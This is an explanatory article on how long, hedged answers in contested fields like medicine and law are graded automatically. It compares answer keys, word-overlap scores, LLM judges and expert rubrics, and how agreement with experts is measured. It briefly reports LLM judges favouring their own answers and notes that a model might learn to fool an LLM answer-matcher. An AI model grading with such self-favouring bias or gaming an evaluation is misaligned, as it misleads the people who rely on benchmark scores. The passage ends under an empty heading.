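# Limits of automated grading for long, hedged answers in contested domains

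## How long answers are graded and what makes some hard to grade

Automated grading uses software to score written answers. Artificial intelligence researchers use it mainly in benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for comparing large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Older benchmarks mostly used multiple-choice questions, which a few lines of code can mark. Many newer ones require the kind of answer a patient or client would want, such as several paragraphs on a diagnosis or the merits of a lawsuit. Few teams of doctors or lawyers can read thousands of these answers every time a developer releases a new model, so a program, often another LLM, grades them instead.

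Anyone who relies on the scores also relies on the grader, whether they are choosing a model for a clinic or claiming that a model refuses dangerous requests. Short factual answers are fairly easy to grade. The grader's reliability is in doubt when answers are long, full of hedges or in a contested domain. Hedges are words or phrases that limit how far the writer commits to a claim, such as "probably" or "in most cases". A domain is contested when qualified experts give different answers, or give different grades to the same answer.

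### One answer under four methods

The following example is an invention, including the question, the answer, the rubric and every grade, although the medical dispute behind it is real. A healthy person of 62 asks whether to start taking aspirin every day to prevent a first heart attack. An LLM replies:

> For most healthy people of 62, starting daily aspirin is probably not worthwhile. It slightly lowers the chance of a first heart attack but raises the chance of serious bleeding, and the two effects roughly cancel out. The balance may differ if your risk of heart disease is high and your risk of bleeding is low, and some specialists would then consider a low dose. It is better not to start until a doctor has looked at both risks. If you already take it, it is better to ask a doctor before stopping.

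Expert bodies disagree about using aspirin to prevent cardiovascular disease. In *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* (2022), the US Preventive Services Task Force found no net benefit in starting aspirin at 60 or older. The American College of Cardiology was more permissive in June 2026. According to Guideline Central's (2026) summary of its statement, low-dose aspirin "might be considered" between 40 and 70 for people with a higher risk of heart disease and no increased risk of bleeding. Holder, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *Eligibility of real-world patients for aspirin primary prevention trials in cardiovascular disease*, call the evidence finely balanced and attribute the variation between national guidelines to that balance.

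Rule-based scoring grades without judgement, using a fixed procedure such as matching an answer key or a keyword. If the key is "no" and the rule searches for that word, the reply scores zero because it doesn't contain "no" as a separate word. A rule that searches for "bleeding" gives it full marks. Some rules count the words or word sequences that the reply shares with a reference answer, which is a model answer usually written by an expert. The grade then depends partly on whether the expert happened to write "bleeding" or "haemorrhage".

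An LLM judge is a language model instructed to grade another model's answer. In the simplest set-up, it returns one number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a typical prompt template, which asks for a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The aspirin reply might get an 8 for its accuracy and caution, or a 6 because it didn't answer a yes-or-no question with yes or no, and the prompt doesn't determine which. A reference answer narrows the judge's choice, but the score then depends on who wrote the reference. The third sentence of the reply looks like an error if the reference follows the Task Force's position, but like the best part if it follows the College's.

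In pairwise comparison the judge sees two replies and picks the better one. The aspirin reply may win for completeness against a blunt "No, the bleeding risk is too high at your age", but lose to a full page with trial results because it has less detail. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, described the single-score, pairwise and reference-guided variants early on, and found that GPT-4 matched people's preferences on general chat more than 80% of the time. They also noted that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models (10 models make 45 pairs per question, 20 make 190), while single scores are likely to drift when someone swaps the judge for another model.

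A rubric is a list of criteria, often with weights, that the grader checks one by one. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish analytic rubrics, which score a few broad qualities separately, from atomic rubrics, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question. An atomic rubric for the aspirin question could run to three lines:

1. Advises against starting daily aspirin (5 points).
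2. Names serious bleeding as a harm (3 points).
3. Tells the person to have a doctor assess their own risks first (2 points).

The reply plainly meets the criteria on bleeding and on the doctor. The other five points depend on how a judge reads the words "probably not worthwhile". One judge takes them as advice against starting and awards 10 out of 10; a stricter judge sees an opinion with an exception and awards 5. The rubric therefore still requires judgement, but only about one line, which a reader can find and object to.

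Real benchmarks show the same spread. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) collected 876 questions that people had asked South Korea's National Fire Agency about fire-safety law, and the agency's official answers. They graded several LLMs' answers to these questions by word overlap with the official answer, by an LLM judge that returned only "correct" or "incorrect", and by pairwise comparison with the official answer. Given the relevant legal texts, three of the models scored as follows.

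| Model | Word overlap (ROUGE-L, out of 100) | Judge marks correct | Judge prefers to the official answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 39.0 | 18.0% | 17.4% |
| Exaone3.5-7.8B | 38.5 | 47.3% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 59.0% | 17.5% |

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scores well below the other two models on word overlap. It ranks first by a wide margin when a judge marks each answer correct or incorrect, and it nearly ties with Qwen3-8B in pairwise comparisons.

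### What makes an answer hard to grade

Length is the most visible difficulty. The aspirin reply contains at least six separate claims in fewer than a hundred words, and an answer to a law exam can run to many pages. A grader who must give a single score has to decide how much an error in the ninth paragraph counts against eight sound ones, and notice when a later passage retracts an earlier one. People also struggle with this. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and programs grade legal answers, reports that human graders give longer answers higher marks.

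Hedging can make even a single sentence hard to grade. Two graders who agree on the medicine can still disagree about whether "probably not worthwhile" counts as advice against aspirin. A hedge is also a claim about how strong the evidence is, and that claim can be right or wrong. On a finely balanced question, a flat "no" may be less accurate than a hedged answer, yet it earns credit under a criterion such as "advises against starting".

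Some claims also take specialist knowledge to grade. Anyone can see that the reply mentions bleeding, but only someone who knows the trials can tell whether benefit and harm "roughly cancel out". LLM judges used to be weak here. In a small test on mathematics problems in 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, and in 3 of 20 once it had a reference solution. Newer judges know far more. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs with objectively correct labels. GPT-4o picked the right answer 67% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 96%. It is harder to know whether a judge has the expertise when there are no such labels to check against. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges on answers from an AI coach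 for dental hygiene students, before any dental hygienist had graded them. The paper warned that judges can agree and still be wrong, for instance because they share a bias.

More knowledge helps a judge much less where the experts themselves disagree. Norman and colleagues ran the same 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the labels record which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The gap between old and new models almost disappeared, with GPT-4o matching the human choice 83% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85%. This is probably because people's preferences vary, so even a perfect judge has no single correct answer to match. Specialists' grades also vary. Nagl cites a German mock law exam in which 15 or 16 correctors graded each script with a model solution but no point scheme. The highest and lowest grades for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale.

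Some of that scatter comes only from the lack of a stated standard. In another German mock exam that Nagl cites, the spread between graders was 5.25 points without a point scheme and 2.94 with one. A scheme for the aspirin question would also make graders agree more, but only by requiring them all to adopt the position of whoever wrote it.

These difficulties call for different remedies and do not always occur together, so it helps to treat them separately. A mathematical proof can be long and require a specialist to check, yet every specialist will give it the same grade. The answer "no" to the aspirin question is short and unhedged but still contested.

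### How researchers measure agreement

Researchers use meta-evaluation to test whether a grader can be trusted, usually by comparing its grades with human grades. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases in which two graders give the same grade. When one label is rare, this measure makes graders look more reliable than they are. Suppose two graders each judge the same 100 criteria and mark 5 as met, but never the same 5. They agree that the other 90 are not met, so their agreement is 90%, even though they never agree that a criterion is met.

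Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement follows from how often each grader uses each label. In the example it is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.905, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, about −0.05. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

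Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. The F1 score for a label is 2b / (2b + d), where b is the number of cases in which both graders use the label and d is the number in which only one does. In the example, F1 is 0 for "met" and 0.95 for "not met", so macro F1 is 0.47.

The choice between these measures can change how reliable a judge appears. Norman and colleagues note that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48, though some of that drop probably comes from ties, which they exclude from the percentage. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) describes a medical case much like the invented one, in which three LLM graders usually agreed on whether an answer had a certain feature because nearly every label was "false", but their kappa was low. When one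 label is this dominant, kappa can be very low even though the graders rarely differ, and *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it for that reason.

Medical benchmarks with rubrics tend to report macro F1. On HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with criteria from physicians, the company's GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 as a grader when compared with physicians' grades, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) got 0.707 when it repeated the test on a sample. Such a score is hard to interpret without a comparison, usually expert-expert agreement, which is how often two experts give the same grade. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) bases its pass mark on this comparison. Three senior physicians graded each criterion, and the automated grader could pass by scoring at or above the lower quartile of the physicians'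 own macro F1 scores.

### High agreement with a one-sided error

Even a judge that does well on all of these measures can give the wrong result. Chae and colleagues had GPT-4o grade its own answers to the fire-safety questions and compared its verdicts with those of human raters. The figures are percentages of all answers.

| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correct** | 61.2 | 0.9 | 62.1 |
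| **Judge: incorrect** | 10.8 | 27.1 | 37.9 |
| **Total** | 72.0 | 28.0 | 100.0 |

The judge and the human graders agree on 88.3% of the answers, with both marking 61.2% correct and 27.1% incorrect. Agreement expected by chance is 0.621 × 0.720 + 0.379 × 0.280, about 0.553, so kappa is (0.883 − 0.553) ÷ (1 − 0.553), about 0.74. Macro F1 is 0.87. Many researchers would accept a judge with these figures, since a common threshold for strong agreement is a kappa of 0.60. But the judge marks 62.1% of the answers correct, while the humans mark 72.0% correct. Of the 11.7 percentage points of disagreement, 10.8 are answers that the humans marked correct and the judge marked incorrect.

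A hypothetical judge that erred just as often, but evenly in both directions (5.85 points each way), would report 72.0% on these answers, the same as the humans. Despite matching the human total, it would have the same agreement as the actual judge (88.3%) and a lower kappa (0.71) and macro F1 (0.85).

Chae and colleagues attribute the judge's strictness to the official answers, which were often brief, so the judge rejected replies with more detail, though elsewhere they blame replies with too little. In one of their cases, a person asked whether vehicle ramps open to the outside air can go without fire detectors. The agency replied that an exemption might apply and told the person to settle the details with the local fire station. GPT-4o listed eight kinds of exempt place as plain fact, including bathrooms and foundries. The judge marked this incorrect, but the human raters marked it correct.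 Chae and colleagues count this as the judge's mistake, but the judge's verdict has some justification because the agency had hedged and GPT-4o did not. The human raters were two of the authors, who had no specialist training and worked from the official answers and the legal texts. Their kappa of 0.88 with each other shows that they applied the same standard, though a fire officer might have applied a different one.

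The damage to a benchmark depends on two rates. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, here 61.2 ÷ 72.0, or 85%. Specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects, here 27.1 ÷ 28.0, or 97%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the relation between them and the published score:

reported share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

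If the judge's error rates on right and wrong answers stayed the same, a model that was right 30% of the time would score about 28%, and one that was right 90% of the time would score about 77%, so this judge underrates the best models most. An imperfect judge can give the correct score at one level of accuracy and the wrong score at others. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows this with a judge that overrates models that are right less than 75% of the time and underrates those that are right more often. Its remedy is to have people grade a sample, estimate the two error rates from it, and solve for the true share of right answers.

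That works only if the rates carry over from one model to the next, and they may not. A judge that marks down extra detail will be harsher on a verbose model than on a terse one. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) therefore asks whether a judge's errors preserve, inflate or reverse the difference a study is meant to measure, regardless of the judge's overall accuracy. In the tests in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), the risk of finding a difference where none existed stayed high on rating scales even when agreement was 0.90, and returned to its normal level only above 0.99.

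Researchers disagree about how to grade these answers. Some would score only what a fixed rule can check, and accept leaving much of a long answer ungraded. Others would use LLM judges, provided experts write the criteria. A more cautious group would keep specialists as the graders, despite the cost. And some argue that a contested question has no single correct grade, so a benchmark should show how expert opinion is divided.

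## The case for scoring only what a fixed rule can check

Evaluators can avoid a grader's errors by asking only questions that a fixed rule can score. If a model has to answer with the letter of an option, a few lines of code can compare that letter with the answer key, and anyone who runs the same code on the same answers gets the same score. Nobody has to decide whether a hedged answer like "probably not worthwhile" counts as advice against aspirin.

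Such tests are also cheap. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, put 3,076 multiple-choice medical questions to 12 models for $60.60, about a sixth of a cent per answer. At that price, researchers can repeat a test until chance variation has little effect on the scores. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models on eight biology tests, ten times each. Outsiders can also check developers' claims. The research group Epoch AI compared the scores that leading developers reported on GPQA Diamond, a science test, with scores from its own runs.

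A key also scores every model by the same standard, but LLM judges don't always do so. In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025), three LLMs judged pairs of answers that included their own. Gemini 2.0 chose its own answer over GPT-4o's 47% of the time. When GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 judged the same match-up, Gemini's answer won 26% of the time.

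### How designers turn expertise into an answer key

GPQA, which Rein and colleagues published in 2024, consists of 448 four-option questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%, while skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, even with web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. So answering the questions requires specialist knowledge, although marking the answers doesn't. The Diamond subset keeps the 198 questions that two experts both answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This also removes many contested questions, because any question on which the two experts chose different answers is excluded.

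The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) covers practical laboratory work, much of which is not in textbooks. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, describes how it built the test in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Sixty-eight virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own experience, each about an experiment that had gone wrong or needed a next step. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and the team dropped any that a non-expert could answer by searching the web, which left 322.

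The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the test's recommended format, multiple response, in which each question comes with four to ten statements and an answer earns credit only if it selects exactly the right ones. This makes guessing less likely to succeed. A blind guess is right one time in 4 on a single-answer question with four options, but one time in 32 on five true-or-false statements and one time in 1,024 on ten.

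The same strictness makes the scores easy to misread. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities, against 43.8% for OpenAI's o3 on the whole test in 2025. By April 2026 a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 had reached 52.0%, above every expert SecureBio had tested. The virologists may still have judged most of the statements correctly, since someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time will get seven out of seven right only 21% of the time (0.8 to the seventh power). *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found that LLMs' scores also dropped significantly when it recast ordinary exam questions as multiple response.

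Some tests instead use short written answers with a key. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that SimpleQA's designers asked for questions with "single, indisputable, short answers that would not change over time".

All these formats require someone to settle every dispute before the test begins. The aspirin question from the previous section would not meet that requirement. A designer could instead ask what the US Preventive Services Task Force concluded in 2022 about starting aspirin at 60 or older. No cardiologist would dispute the answer key, but the question tests whether a model knows a guideline, which is a narrower skill than advising a healthy 62-year-old. Even a careful answer key can leave some doubt. SecureBio describes its own as the consensus of a few virologists, and has seen a few cases where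 AI systems consistently disagree with it.

### What multiple choice leaves out

Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025) argue in *EXPERTLONGBENCH* that GPQA and MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, prioritise ease of grading over realistic expert work. Their benchmark has 1,050 samples across 11 tasks from nine fields. One task is to summarise a lawsuit from its court filings, which can take a skilled lawyer more than 10 hours. Each task has a rubric listing what the output must contain, with 26 items for the lawsuit summary. For each item, an LLM extracts the relevant passages from the model's output and from a reference written by a human expert, and GPT-4o judges whether the two match.

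The best of the 11 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had an average F1 score of 26.8%. Yet the models produced something relevant for over 67% of the items, so much of what they wrote covered the right topics with the wrong content. These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones would probably do better. But a multiple-choice exam could hardly have revealed this fault, because its designers write every option.

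Researchers can measure part of the loss by removing the answer options from existing questions. When Nananukul and Kejriwal did this to 2,576 medical exam questions, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Some of that drop is probably an artefact, because they did not filter out questions that make little sense without the options. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that were specific enough to stand alone and had one correct answer, which removed more than half of their set. On the 126 GPQA Diamond questions that remained, accuracy still fell by more than 20%, to 60% for the best model they tested.

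Diagnostic cases allow a fairer comparison, because "What is the diagnosis?" makes sense with or without answer options. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, tested seven models on 1,035 such cases and found an average accuracy of 76.9% with options and 57.0% without. The real gap may be wider, since two physicians who checked a sample confirmed only 68.7% of the matches the study's LLM judge had accepted.

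Multiple choice also raises the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones. On questions about the news, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 11 points and the much weaker GPT-4o mini's by 21. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests, the average lead of a developer's larger model over its smaller one grew from 10.1 points to 13.4 when the answer options were removed.

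Part of the explanation is that the answer options contain clues to the right one. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, where random guessing would score 10%. A model that sees the question doesn't have to rely on these clues, but the result shows how much they could contribute to its score.

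When a model judges each multiple-choice option separately, it can't compare the options. This brings its total score closer to the true one but doesn't reliably identify which questions it can answer. On hard mathematics problems, where software can check written answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 50% when it judged options separately and about 52% when it wrote out its own answers, but the two methods often credited it with different questions. Their agreement was only 0.43 on Scott's pi, a chance-corrected measure similar to Cohen's kappa. Agreement between ordinary multiple choice and written answers was even lower, at 0.26.

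Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching as a replacement for multiple choice. The model answers without seeing options, and a second LLM decides only whether the answer means the same as the key. Agreement on the mathematics problems rose to 0.97 or more, at about the same cost. The method keeps the key but again relies on a judge, though the judge's task is much easier. It also requires a single correct answer. The study didn't test what happens when a model gives a vague answer or offers several at once, and a long, hedged reply on aspirin may do both.

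### Why word overlap fails on long answers

An older approach applies a fixed rule to the long answer itself, by measuring how many words it shares with a reference answer. ROUGE-1, one of the simplest such measures, combines two fractions, as *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) sets out:

precision = shared words ÷ words in the answer

recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference

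ROUGE-1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is the ten-word sentence "Daily aspirin is not recommended for healthy adults over 60". Three invented answers would score as follows.

| Answer | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Daily aspirin is recommended for healthy adults over 60." | 9/9 | 9/10 | 0.95 |
| "Without heart disease, people past 60 should avoid taking aspirin every day." | 2/12 | 2/10 | 0.18 |
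| A sound 100-word answer that includes the reference sentence word for word | 10/100 | 10/10 | 0.18 |

The first answer is dangerously wrong but gets almost full marks, because it omits only "not", one word in ten. The second gives the reference's advice in different words and gets almost nothing. The third loses marks for every word of explanation it adds. ROUGE-L, a common variant that counts only words appearing in the same order as in the reference, also gives the first answer 0.95.

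Longer texts make this worse. A good long answer can be phrased in more ways, so a typical one shares a smaller proportion of its wording with any single reference. A missing "not" also lowers the score less. Omitting it from an otherwise perfect copy of a 100-word reference would lower ROUGE-1 only to 0.995.

BERTScore was designed to recognize paraphrases. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. The program then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. "Avoid" can earn some credit for resembling "not recommended", but reversing a claim still changes only a few of the many words being averaged. LLM judges can catch such reversals. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) had LLMs write the conclusions of medical meta-analyses from the abstracts of the original studies, and in one condition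 reversed the factual claims in the abstracts. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the false abstracts. A panel of LLM judges compared its conclusions with the published ones, and its average grade dropped from 3.16 to 1.01 out of 5.

*ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of error on radiology reports. In one pair, "No evidence of pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) became "Pneumothorax is present". In another, "No pleural effusion is seen" became "There is no definite pleural effusion", a change no clinician would mind. The paper found that existing measures often failed to separate dangerous changes from harmless ones and penalised harmless rewording too heavily.

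Xian and colleagues show where overlap works. They collected 5,236 long answers from seven LLMs, most of them small and all now old, and had people rate 2,079 of them for correctness and informativeness. The questions came from three sets. WikiEval has factual questions based on Wikipedia pages, ASQA has ambiguous factual questions with several short correct answers, and ANTIQUE has open-ended questions from users of Yahoo! Answers. The table gives the rank correlation between each automatic score and the human ratings, averaged over the seven models. A correlation of 1 means the score and the ratings put the answers in the same order, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

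| Automatic score | WikiEval | ASQA | ANTIQUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| BERTScore | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Exact match with short answers | – | 0.43 | – |
| GPT-4 judge, brief instructions | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 judge, detailed instructions | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

On WikiEval, counting shared words did slightly better than the judge. On ASQA, a rule that only checked whether the long answer contained the short correct answers did about as well as a judge with brief instructions. The rules failed on the open-ended questions, where a good answer need not resemble the reference. A fixed rule can still work on a long answer if the marks depend on a few facts that everyone would state in similar words.

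### A narrow score or a broad one

Supporters of fixed rules can accept all of this and still prefer a valid score, even if it covers less, to a broader one of doubtful validity. Even Chandak and colleagues concede that multiple choice reliably measures performance on multiple-choice tests. They suggest reporting it alongside answer matching because a model might learn to fool an LLM matcher, and a high score on answer matching but not on multiple choice would then look suspicious.

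ExpertLongBench shows how doubtful a broad score can be. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of early 2025, averaged 23.2%, just behind the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B at 23.4%. Ruan and colleagues conclude that Claude is less suited to expert workflows, but it is also possible that the scoring missed real differences in quality. They used GPT-4o as the only judge, citing its high agreement with Gemini 2.0 Flash, but two LLMs can share a bias.

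The more pressing problem for fixed-rule tests is that many are now too easy for current models. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page lists a top score of 95.45% as of September 2026, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls the old approach of using short, text-only, easily graded tasks obsolete, and recommends more work on outputs that are hard to grade. But it points out that harder tests don't always need a judge. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, and a program can check any proposed solution.

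That option exists in mathematics because checking a solution can be much easier than finding one, but nobody has a program that can check advice on aspirin. In medicine or law, narrow scores are therefore defensible only if people conclude no more than the test measured, which is difficult even for the test's designers. For example, SecureBio announced its virology results under a title about "expert-level virology assistance" before studies had tested whether such assistance improves work in real laboratories.

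## The case for model judges working from expert criteria

Supporters of rubrics argue that a benchmark can score long answers without an expert reading each one. Deciding what a good reply about aspirin should contain takes medical training, but any careful reader can check whether a reply tells the person to see a doctor first. Experts should therefore write the rubric once, and an LLM judge can then apply each criterion to any number of replies. Unlike a fixed rule, the judge can recognise the same advice in different words.

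*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into rules for rubric writers. For the benchmark, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 questions about law and finance and 19,356 criteria for grading the answers. Each criterion had to test only one thing, include all the information a grader needs, and be clear enough for most readers to agree on whether an answer meets it. Together, the criteria for a question had to cover everything in a perfect answer. One criterion deducts points if "The response discusses IRC Section 355", a section of the US tax code that is irrelevant to the question. A grader can apply this criterion without knowing any tax law, because an expert has already decided that the section is irrelevant.

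The professionals could also remove some disputes in advance. Akyürek and colleagues encouraged them to hint at the relevant jurisdiction, partly to make the rubrics less subjective. A question that lawyers would dispute in general may have a clear answer under one state's law.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

PRBench takes its scoring method from HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026). *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the project involved 262 physicians.

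Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes the reply. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, describe how the scoring works. Every criterion carries points, which are positive for something the reply should contain and negative for an error or a danger. It also belongs to one of five areas: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following. The judge, GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's version, decides whether the reply meets each criterion. A program then calculates the score:

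score for one conversation = points for all the criteria met ÷ total of the positive points

The invented aspirin rubric from the first section had three criteria, worth 5, 3 and 2 points. Suppose it also had a fourth, "Tells people who already take aspirin to stop without asking a doctor", worth −6. A reply that meets all four criteria scores (5 + 3 + 2 − 6) ÷ 10, or 0.4. A reply that only names the risk of bleeding and gives the dangerous advice scores (3 − 6) ÷ 10, or −0.3. One bad reply can therefore cancel part of the credit for good ones, although a model's average over all conversations cannot fall below 0.

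OpenAI tested its judge against 186 of the physicians, who had made 60,896 decisions on whether a reply met a criterion. The judge had the macro F1 of 0.709 mentioned earlier, and Borgohain and Mariathas report that it agreed with physicians 55% to 75% of the time, the same range as physicians' agreement with each other. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a similar macro F1 of 0.698 for an open model, Gemma-4-31B, on the same data, and 0.672 for physicians when each was compared with the others who had graded the same reply.

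This meta-evaluation covers only 34 general criteria, which apply to many conversations and concern matters such as emergency referrals and hedging. It leaves out the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations, and a judge may handle those differently. When *MeditronFO* compared Gemma's grades for one model with OpenAI's published scores, Gemma was 6.4 points stricter on the general criteria but more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the specific ones.

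Hisada and colleagues provide better evidence on specific criteria. They adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japanese medical practice. Pairs of physicians independently decided whether a reply met each criterion, and the team then settled their disagreements. Nine model-judge set-ups, all using recent models, had macro F1 scores of 0.795 to 0.851 against the settled verdicts, while the two physicians scored 0.756 against each other. This comparison somewhat favours the models, because a settled verdict is less erratic than one physician's opinion. Even so, it suggests that current LLMs can apply detailed medical criteria about as reliably as a physician.

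### Whether a judge is as good as one more expert

The claim that model judges agree with experts about as often as experts agree with each other dates back to a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with human graders in 85% of comparisons when ties were excluded, while the graders agreed with each other in 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Zheng and colleagues described their 58 graders as experts, but most were graduate students. The 80 questions covered general topics, including a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii. The result is therefore weak evidence about grading in medicine or law, but several teams have since made the same comparison with specialists.

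For PRBench, two experts and three LLM judges graded answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks, criterion by criterion.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used pairwise comparison instead of a rubric. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and typically take a professional about seven hours. Experts from the relevant occupation compared work by AI systems and human professionals without being told which was which. OpenAI built a judge on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons.

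In *QUARCH*, Prakash, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested models on computer architecture (the design of processors and memory systems). Eleven experts graded 925 written answers, and the model judge compared the same answers with a reference answer.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) set a more subjective task in *InsightPro*. Three experts and five LLM judges scored 72 ideas for AI research on six qualities, including importance, novelty and soundness.

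| Study | Judge | Measure | Judge with human graders | Human graders with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-4 | Agreement, without ties | 85% | 81% |
| Akyürek and colleagues | o4-mini | Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Built on GPT-5 | Agreement, with part credit for ties | 66% | 71% |
| Prakash and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Agreement | 89.4% | 90.9% |
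| Liu and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | Correlation | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The PRBench result is best read as a tie. The judge has a slightly higher kappa, but the experts have a slightly higher macro F1 (0.813 against 0.801). Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, did worse on both measures, with a kappa of 0.535.

The GDPval gap is larger than it looks. Its measure gives half credit when one grader declares a tie and the other picks a winner, so two graders choosing between win, tie and loss at random would score 56%. If that is roughly the right baseline, the experts are 15 points above chance and the judge only 10. The judge also agreed less with experts on work from OpenAI's more capable models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to the tendency of LLMs to favour their own answers. They excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks because the judge could not grade them reliably, and they do not consider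 it a full substitute for experts. A detailed rubric might have narrowed the gap, but the tasks also involved slides, spreadsheets and audio, which are hard for a judge to assess even with a rubric.

In the QuArch test, the judge's errors were almost evenly balanced. It accepted 47 answers that the experts rejected and rejected 51 that they accepted, so it marked 54.1% of the answers correct, close to the experts' 54.5%. The fire-safety judge in the first section had a similar rate of agreement, but its errors were nearly all in the same direction.

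In QuArch, the judge appears to have trailed the experts by more than the figures of 89.4% and 90.9% suggest. The first is how often the judge agreed with the experts' majority verdict, and the second is how often two experts agreed with each other. The two experts disagreed on 84 of the 925 answers, and a third expert decided those cases by siding with one of them. On average, then, each of the first two matched the majority verdict 95.5% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the experts' reliability, because their own votes helped form the majority, but it suggests that the judge was still behind them. QuArch is also a favourable case for a judge because most of its questions have a correct answer that an expert can write down, which is less often true in medicine or law.

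### Whether stronger models make better judges

Supporters expect judges to improve with each generation of models, and the InsightPro results fit that expectation. Qwen3.8-27B, the weakest of the five judges, correlated with the experts at only 0.43, and agreement rose with model strength, up to 0.59 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra had also written all 72 ideas, but this probably didn't inflate its correlation much, since a general bias toward its own work would have raised all the scores together.

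Hisada and colleagues found almost the reverse. In their test, Qwen3.8-27B was the best of the nine judge set-ups, with a macro F1 of 0.851, and the much stronger GPT-6.1-Sol was the worst, with 0.795. Qwen also did better with step-by-step reasoning off than on.

The difference between the tasks may explain this. Scoring the importance of a research idea requires knowing the field, so a more knowledgeable model has an advantage. A judge that checks a physician's criterion can rely on the physician's knowledge, and a model that reasons at length may start to second-guess the criterion instead of applying it. If so, the results support the central idea behind rubrics, that a good one lets even a fairly small model grade specialist answers, but a stronger model will not automatically apply a rubric better. Two studies with different measures and experts are only weak evidence for this.

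### Whether the rubric contains everything that matters

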